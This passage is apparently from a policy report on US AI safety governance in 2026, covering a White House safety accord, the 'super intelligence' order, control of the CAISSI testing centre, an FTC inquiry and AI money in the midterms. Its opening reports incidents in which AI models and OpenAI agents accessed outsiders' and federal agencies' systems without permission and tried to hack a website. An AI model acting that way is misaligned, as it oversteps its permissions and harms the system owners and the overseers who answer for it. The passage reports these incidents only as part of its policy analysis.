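The companies kept disclosing incidents. By late September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nextgov, which covers government technology, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from two federal agencies, the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

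On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump met company leaders at the White House. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with him. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
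- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this work and receives the reports

Under the pact, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. This provision is the clearest effect of the summer's incidents on the text.

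Large American companies already use much the same structure for their accounts. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, requires managers to assess their financial controls, outside auditors to check them at larger companies, and independent directors to oversee the auditors. It also created a public body to inspect the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord sets up similar checks inside the company but no public supervision of them.

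An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. Accountants have detailed standards, but the signatories only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety. Until those exist, two auditors could look at the same controls and reach opposite conclusions.

The accord still goes further in some ways than the commitments Biden obtained in 2023. Those focused on tests before release, while the accord also covers training and adds outside checks of a company's controls, which even California's SB 53 lacks. Trump also got signatures from xAI, which had not joined Biden's commitments, and Meta, which had refused to follow the EU's code of practice. However, Amazon and Microsoft signed only the 2023 commitments. Biden's signatories also promised to report publicly on what their models could do, whereas auditors under the accord report to the company's board.

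### Whether self-policing can work

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that he wanted "tremendous self-policing" by AI companies, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Nearly six weeks after the signing, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

The administration had a reasonable case for this approach, because engineers inside a company see a model long before any official does, and Trump got the promises far faster than Congress could have passed a law. Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The companies also have reasons to cooperate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White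 House that the public needed to be confident the technology works as intended.

The approach depends on companies keeping their promises even when doing so is expensive. A developer that delays a model because of a bad audit may lose customers to a competitor with a more lenient auditor. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both called for slower AI development before the meeting, which suggests they felt this competitive pressure. The accord does little to relieve it, because no company can be sure the others are complying.

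The signatories accepted that turning the measures into laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, although Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules.

California's SB 53 could already make some of the promises enforceable. If a large developer writes the accord's audits into the safety framework that the law requires and then skips them, the state can fine it. The developer could avoid this by leaving the audits out or amending the framework.

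### The order to say "super intelligence"

Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the preferred term in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Trump's order instead gives the new name, "super intelligence", the existing legal definition of AI, as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it could include a program that recommends films.

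The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send Congress wording for a new definition. A president can't rewrite a statute, so laws that mention artificial intelligence keep the term unless Congress changes them. His definition could matter more than the name, because a legal definition can determine which systems a later rule covers.

Within a day of the order, NIST had retitled its web page on the subject "Super intelligence", though the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name changed little by itself, but officials were also changing who controlled the centre.

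### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It will also deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Its task is to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. It has four leaders, who report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles:

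- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

The list leaves out nearly everyone who fought over AI policy in the summer, including Scott Bessent, Sean Cairncross, Howard Lutnick and Kratsios, who all kept their other responsibilities. Wiles sided with Bessent in wanting the government to check models before release, and the new reporting line gives her more influence.

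The Force's leaders also have different interests. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the testing framework covers. Michael's department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Kupor was once a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which led the campaign against SB 1047.

A single body to coordinate policy could help with the confusion that companies complained about in May. But the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the Commerce Department and Cairncross's office all had roles already, and the Force adds another group. The Force has no member from the Commerce Department, which employs the testing centre's staff. Trump created it on his own authority, so he or his successor can dissolve it the same way.

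### Who controls the testing centre

Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the testing centre, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre.

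That would have been in April, around the time the centre lost its new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment. It also helps explain why Cairncross could take part in the June decision to stop the centre publishing its results, when the centre still formally belonged to the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees. This account and the earlier one may describe different stages of the same plan.

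CAISI was weak in other ways. It still had no permanent head after Chris Fall resigned in July, and other staff had left. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its research. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Not counting the temporary loan for 2026, the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Congress has not increased the centre's regular funding since 2024, although the models it tests have become far more capable.

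Critics told the Associated Press that White House control could politicise findings on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials might change or play down a result to please the AI industry. The centre was never legally independent, but it used to publish its evaluations, which made it harder for politicians to misrepresent them. Now the people who receive its results also decide whether to share them.

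Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this some support, since the centre had little say in the decision to take Anthropic's models offline. Testers who work beside senior officials might at least be heard before the next such decision.

So far the evidence favours the critics. In the months after Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre, it lost two directors and stopped publishing, and its annual budget did not grow. Moving three senior people out of such a small body could also weaken its testing, even if the move improves communication. A larger budget or a return to publishing would be good evidence for the other view.

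The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets national standards, crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. American carmakers also police themselves to some extent, because they certify that their own cars meet the standards and don't need approval before selling them. But the government tests some of the cars and can order a recall, whereas CAISSI can only test the models that companies choose to provide.

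### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC, unlike CAISSI, can force companies to provide information. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and people at other AI companies received similar demands.

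Congress gave the FTC its power over unfair and deceptive practices in 1938, so the agency did not need a new AI law. A company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be deceiving its customers. The same reasoning could apply to a company that signed the September accord, publicly promised audits and never carried them out.

The FTC often settles such cases with a consent order, which can bind a company for 20 years and require regular outside audits. Facebook accepted one over privacy in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A similar order could make an AI company's voluntary promises legally binding and remain in force after the president who obtained them leaves office.

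However, consumer law is a poor substitute for a law on frontier models. The FTC usually acts after something has gone wrong, and a company can be honest about a dangerous model. The inquiry could also become political. Ferguson is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI while helping to lead a body that reports to Trump, whose administration has already fought one of the two companies in court. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

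On 16 November, California also sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### What was in force in early December

Federal support for AI safety was more visible in December than in March, but most of it still depended on Trump or on the companies. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

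| Measure | Can it compel a developer to act? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing framework | No | The president |
| September accord | No | Any signatory, for itself |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | The president |
| CAISSI | No | The commerce secretary, or Congress by refusing money |
| FTC inquiry | Yes, to provide documents and testimony | The FTC |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, to publish and follow a safety plan and report incidents | California's legislature, or Congress by preemption |
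| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027, with similar duties | New York's legislature, or Congress by preemption |

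## 2025 and 2026: public opinion, campaign money and the midterm elections

By late 2026, polls had shown for more than three years that Americans wanted stricter rules for AI, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models. Politicians could disregard the polls because few people voted on the issue. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI investors and AI safety advocates both spent heavily on a general election for the first time. Many voters also said that AI, or at least its data centres, had affected their choice.

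### What people said when pollsters asked

In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 registered voters whether they would rather slow down or speed up the development of AI. Seventy-two per cent wanted to slow it down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, paid for that poll, but the Pew Research Center, which had no stake in the result, found similar unease a few weeks later. It asked 11,201 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent more excited than concerned.

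These views hardly changed over the next two years, and the parties barely differed. When Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, had surveyed 3,128 adults that spring. Eighty per cent chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent chose faster development with fewer rules. Keeping the rules was the choice of 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans.

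The House of Representatives nevertheless voted in May 2025 for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

Opinion was also less settled on particular bills. When the AI Policy Institute polled Californians in August 2024, it described SB 1047 mainly as a requirement to test advanced models, and 70 per cent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told voters in its own poll that the bill would create a new state agency and could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars, and only 28 per cent supported it. Most people had probably never heard of the bill, so they were reacting to the description they were given. A governor who saw both polls had little reason to fear voters whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

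### How much AI weighed with voters

AI had low salience, meaning that it mattered little to voters compared with other issues. In an NBC News poll in October 2026, only 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, while the cost of living came first. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that this was still a large increase, since practically nobody would have given that answer in 2024.

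After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

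NBC's exit poll seems to contradict these findings, mostly because it asked a different question. In the poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy. A voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the most important.

It also matters what voters thought they were being asked. Reason describes the exit poll question as about "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses the same description when it reports a similar result from its own exit polls. A voter angry about a nearby building site could truthfully answer yes without having any opinion on whether the government should test frontier models.

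### Whether party leaders can change minds

Voters may drop a loosely held view when their party takes the other side. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated this in experiments published in 2003 as *Party over Policy*. He showed liberal and conservative students a generous or a strict welfare programme. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which party supported the programme, they mostly followed their party, even if the programme was the opposite of what they would normally want. They also denied that the party's position had influenced them.

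The experiments were about welfare, so they can only suggest what might happen with AI. The dispute over data centres is a rough test outside the laboratory, and in it most Republican voters did not follow their party's lead. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Trump also praised data centres. Yet most Republicans told CBS News' exit pollsters that they did not want one in their area, although they had mostly voted for Republican candidates.

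Model testing may be different, because almost nobody has direct experience of a frontier model evaluation, whereas people can see a data centre and worry about their electricity bill. Voters therefore have more reason to rely on politicians they trust. Newsweek found that the two parties' lawmakers held similar average positions on AI safety, and as long as that continues, voters have no clear party line to follow. If one party turned firmly against testing, the large majorities that support it in polls could shrink quickly.

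### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had led the campaign against SB 1047, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. The network wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state ones. It said it would oppose politicians who held the industry back, according to Fortune (2025).

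The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the method is to collect a huge sum, attack a few candidates who want regulation, and give money to friendly or potentially friendly politicians in both parties. Leading the Future has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors.

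By July the three super PACs had spent $24.7 million, according to Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending. They had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats and $8 million opposing Democrats. Nearly all of that $8 million was spent against Alex Bores.

CNBC reported that summer that 25 of the 28 candidates the network backed had won their primaries and one had lost. But many of the winners would have won without its help. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reports that American Mission spent about $1.26 million on two Texas Republicans whose races were never close.

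Backing likely winners costs little and may still bring influence, since members of Congress remember who supported them and fear a group that seems never to lose. It can also inflate a group's win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the candidates Fairshake backed in 2026 won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Public First and its allies

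Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. It supports stronger safeguards, more transparency from AI developers and keeping advanced technology away from China. By the end of June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

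Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million and later raised the total to $40 million. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, though such a gift can free up other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

The contest was only partly a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic, though news reports often described it as one. Leading the Future's largest donors included venture capitalists with investments across the industry, and Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The other side also had donors from outside Anthropic. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started giving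 because he feared Leading the Future would scare candidates into silence.

Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that both networks mostly kept AI out of their advertisements in nearly 50 races. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries, the AI and cryptocurrency groups talked mainly about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies. The people with the largest financial stake in AI policy apparently did not think the issue would win votes for either side.

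Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, took the opposite approach and attacked candidates by name over AI. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together is led by Democrats including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. Gage calls them AI populists because they are more concerned with who controls the technology than with the technology itself. Guardrails also opposed some Democrats, and others in the party warned that this could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

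### Why the published totals differ

News reports put AI money in the midterms at anything from $48 million to $250 million. The figures count different things:

- $48 million is what AI safety groups and individual donors had spent on candidates by mid-October, according to Curi. It leaves out the industry's side.
- $72.3 million is what AI-focused super PACs on both sides had reported spending for or against candidates by 6 November. Gage takes it from a tracker run by the AI news site Transformer and splits it into $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from its opponents.
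- $79 million is a rival count by the writer Molly White of AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, cited by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two trackers probably disagree about which committees to include.
- $107 million is money that AI groups had raised by mid-August, when they had spent only $55.5 million of it, as Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported.
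- $112 million is spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together on the general election alone, in White, in *Election results*. Either this figure or the previous one could be behind the claim that AI groups spent about $110 million.
- $250 million is the total for both industries, including primaries. Most of it was cryptocurrency money.

The best estimate of spending on AI policy is therefore $70 million to $80 million, and the industry's opponents spent more than the industry did. That is a lot for one issue, but only about 2 per cent of what outside groups spent on congressional races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts at $3.69 billion.

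Leading the Future said in April that its network had raised more than $140 million, but three months later Citation Needed could find only $75.8 million in its super PACs' accounts. The difference may be pledges and money held by the nonprofit.

### The race for New York's 12th District

In October 2025 Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and one of the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary to replace the retiring Jerry Nadler in Congress. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any in the country. Democrats nearly always win it, so the primary would in effect decide who took the seat.

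Leading the Future made Bores its first major target. In one advertisement, it warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation, according to WYSU (2026). The network spent about $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other groups brought the total to $19 million, Fortune (2026) calculated. The two networks spent around two-fifths of their primary money on this contest.

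Bores lost on 23 June to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. The attacks may have hurt Bores, but his supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one, so money alone does not explain the result. Lasher was also a strong candidate who had once worked for Nadler.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, the advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, argued that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in this version, and $19 million of advertising in Bores's favor would also make an obscure candidate better known. But he noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, which would be odd if the group thought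 it had caused the loss.

The result did little for opponents of regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a pause on building data centres. On the night he won, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat a candidate who supported AI rules, and the safety groups had spent more than twice as much on the race, even though Lasher supported such rules too.

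The attack could still have worked as a warning to politicians elsewhere. According to a news story reposted by Encode AI, Carson called the defeat tactical but a "strategic victory", because it showed that a candidate attacked over AI safety would get help. Some evidence for this came the same day, when Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill in Utah had stalled under White House pressure, won a state senate contest while openly criticising AI super PACs.

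Leading the Future became more cautious after New York. Sledge found in late October that the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its biggest gamble was backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network reportedly spent $4.8 million on Graham, though federal records showed only $3.2 million.

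The network also backed losing Republican candidates in two House races, in Montana and North Carolina. Its one notable success outside safe seats was Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat.

All four Democrats whom Gage lists for Public First won. One was Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who took Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. But of the five Republicans on her list, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats, the results were:

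| | Democrats backed | Republicans backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed the best record, since all 11 of the candidates they targeted lost. That total counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups targeted him. The ten candidates were nine Republicans and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

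Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, nearly 20 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centres and other large developments. Reason counted two industry wins on the day after the election, but later counts agree on one.

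The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans also opposed data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

### Whether AI safety won

Many of the winners saw the results as a victory for AI regulation. Public First called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* said that the midterms had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation.

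The national swing to the Democrats explains most of this. Of the 13 candidates in the table, 12 were either Democrats who won or Republicans who lost. Only 8 were either Public First candidates who won or Leading the Future candidates who lost. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the industry's candidate, the Democrat Moskowitz, won.

The same problem affects Newsweek's finding that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI boosters. This would be evidence that boosting AI hurt candidates if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats, but Newsweek gave no figure for that group. Almost any position that most Republicans shared would also have been common among those who lost.

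Victories in safe seats are also little evidence of how popular either side's ideas are. Wiener's election gives Congress one of the best-known writers of AI safety laws, which may matter a great deal for future bills. But no Republican had a realistic chance in San Francisco, so his win doesn't show whether AI safety is popular in the rest of the country.

The votes on data centres are harder to explain by party. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that voted for restrictions. In these places the public did turn against the industry, although the votes were held where people already cared about the subject. In May 2026, seven in ten Americans had also told Gallup that they opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

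But these voters worried mainly that data centres would raise electricity prices, according to Reason, which ties the issue to wider anger about the cost of living. They also complained about water use and the environment. Most were not asking for safer models, and none of the 41 measures concerned testing models or reporting accidents.

It is unclear whether campaigning on data centres won Democrats votes. In an exit poll published by the advocacy group Climate Power, battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. One explanation, suggested by Reason, is that by November candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set Democrats apart. Campaigns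 in difficult seats may also have been more willing to run such advertisements.

Some of the anger probably did extend to AI itself. Persily thought wider fears about the technology shaped how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared for their careers. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat there after calling AI the most important issue of the election and proposing a ban on superintelligence. He tied it closely to jobs and affordability, and it was a good year for Democrats, so his win does not show how voters would have responded to the ban alone.

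Even so, Leading the Future failed in its goal of showing that supporting AI regulation could end a political career. Its main target lost, but to a co-sponsor of his own bill, and several other supporters of AI rules won. Politicians now have less reason to fear the industry's money than they did in 2025, although the network still has more than $20 million and plans to spend in 2028.

Democratic control may change policy on data centres more than on AI safety, since Newsweek found a wide gap between the parties on data centres and a narrow one on safety. A new federal law would still need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future pointed out, and probably Trump's signature. A member of Congress can also satisfy most voters who are angry about data centres by blocking construction or making technology companies pay for their own electricity, and neither measure would require developers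 to test frontier models.

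## How advocates have tried to make support last, and what the record shows

AI safety advocates began in 2023 by persuading individual leaders, and started spending on campaigns only later. After Trump returned to office, they looked for ways to make support outlast the politician who gave it. By December 2026, most of their methods had been tested by a change of government or a serious incident.

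### Briefing leaders

In 2023, experts briefed leaders on what AI can do, what could go wrong and what governments should do about it. These briefings helped produce two institutes and a summit within months. But when Sunak and Biden left office, their successors had no obligation to act on what the experts had told them.

Briefings can also make later warnings less credible. In December 2024, Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who shares many of the advocates' worries, explained how. Advocates usually say that a particular disaster is unlikely but worth preventing. After a hurried meeting or a news story, however, listeners may remember only the disaster. If it doesn't happen, they are less likely to believe the next warning, even if the evidence for it is better. Early rules have a similar problem, because companies must do the paperwork now, while the benefit comes later and few people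 notice it.

Some early warnings now look more accurate than they did. In 2024 Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and Claude Mythos appeared in April 2026. Leicht had acknowledged that a sudden jump in AI capabilities would make his argument less persuasive.

Officials who had dismissed hypothetical harms reacted to Mythos within days, so any loss of credibility did not stop them from acting. That loss may have affected whom they trusted, since they assigned the new tests mainly to security agencies and dropped Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher, as head of the US testing centre.

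### What Leicht and Whittlestone recommended

Leicht published a fuller diagnosis on 17 February 2025, six days after Vance's speech in Paris. He argued that politicians had three possible reasons to support AI safety, and that none of them applied:

- Voters did not demand it. They approved of safety rules in polls but cared much more about other issues, while opponents could link their own case to economic growth and American supremacy.
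- Neither party had adopted it. Republicans associated it with Biden and attacked it for that, but Democrats did not care enough to enact it when they won.
- It cost too much for a quiet bipartisan deal. Congress can pass such deals when few people are watching, but only if neither party has much to gain by attacking them.

Leicht then warned advocates against two tempting responses. The first was to rename safety "security" and keep the same agenda. People in Congress would ask what had changed, he wrote, and the answer could not be that "security sounds great to Republicans". The second was to accept easy victories that would cause trouble later, such as broad state laws or alliances with opponents of data centres.

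Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was more optimistic. Her *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* described three paths. Advocates could try to raise politicians’ or the public’s interest in AI safety. They could accept the current level of interest and find measures that reduced AI risks while genuinely serving another goal. Or they could prepare policies for when interest rose again. She thought different organisations could do all three at once.

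Leicht believed advocates would have to give up some demands to win over Republicans. Whittlestone thought advocates could make progress where their aims already overlapped with those of governments.

### Bills to put the US testing centre into law

Since 2024, Congress has considered several bills to establish the testing centre in law but has passed none, even though the measure seemed modest enough for both parties to accept.

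In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act by voice vote, but Ted Cruz stopped it from going further. On 26 February 2026 the Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn reintroduced it, MeriTalk reported. Young's office promoted the bill as a way to help innovation, economic growth and national security (*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026).

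In April, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, opened his much broader *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) with a section on the centre.

In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have given the centre $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre would also have certified the private auditors that large developers would have had to hire, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

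Three weeks later the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, a separate bipartisan bill by Obernolte. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, promised to work on the figure later but did not want to endanger the bill.

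An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must vote separately to provide the money. For 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which up to $10 million could go to the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*.

The Trump administration has asked for more than the committee voted to authorise. Its request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027 while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 per cent (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). By early December the centre's regular funding had not increased.

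Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The day before, the House had passed a bill about who should pay for data centres' electricity. All pending bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the centre's sponsors will probably have to start again.

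Leicht's diagnosis only partly explains this. The centre was cheap enough to win a unanimous committee vote, so cost was not the main obstacle. But few voters would reward a party leader for giving it floor time, which supports his point about public pressure. Obernolte and Trahan's draft also made the centre, which most members accepted, part of a bargain over the disputed issue of preemption.

A statute might also have protected the centre less than its supporters hoped. The commerce secretary would still have appointed the director under that draft, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), so the law would not have kept Burns in his job.

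### Recasting safety as security

Advocates have recast safety as security by emphasising threats that defence and intelligence officials already take seriously, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Reich, who had worked at the American institute, said in March 2025 that its fairly narrow focus on national security was helpful because the Trump administration needed that expertise as much as Biden's had. After the institute became CAISI, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the survival of its "core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

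The security focus gave the centre allies inside the government. Its taskforce on national security risks began in 2024 with experts from six departments and agencies, and had participants from more than ten by May 2026, according to NIST. Testing foreign models also remained acceptable to Republicans. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, so the order that month to stop publishing evaluations may not have covered work on Chinese models.

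But once officials see a risk as a security matter, security agencies have a good claim to take over the work. When the NSA gained its role in the June 2026 tests, outsiders learned little about the results, and dangers other than cyberattacks got less attention.

If Burns lost his job because he had worked for Anthropic, Leicht was right that a new label would not hide old connections. The renaming of the American centre and the British institute does not really contradict his warning, because he had said that a new name could work if the agenda changed first, and in both cases the government chose the name and also changed the mandate.

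Some advocates dislike the approach because it obscures what they are worried about. In the comments on *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply to Leicht, one commenter said his main concern was still how to stop AI from killing everyone, even if that was an unfashionable way to put it.

### Measures that also serve other aims

Whittlestone gave three examples of her second path. Governments could fund technologies that reduce the risks from AI, such as faster vaccine development, which would also appeal to politicians who want growth. They could get better at monitoring AI, which would help them spot threats and commercial opportunities. And they could prepare for emergencies such as AI-assisted attacks on power or water systems. Even a government that doubts the more extreme risks would find these preparations useful.

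Britain has come closest to following this advice. Its October 2026 package funded both its institute and defences against biological threats, and a chancellor could defend all of it without mentioning extinction. This does not show that Whittlestone persuaded anyone.

The risk is that the other aim displaces safety. In arguing for more money for the US centre, Gates and Szakal list innovation, the adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors before cybersecurity and biological threats. Officials who fund a testing body to speed up adoption have little reason to welcome a result that delays an American model. Whittlestone insisted that the second benefit be genuine, partly to keep advocates honest, but a government that gets a genuine second benefit may still stop caring about safety.

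### Proposals ready for the next crisis

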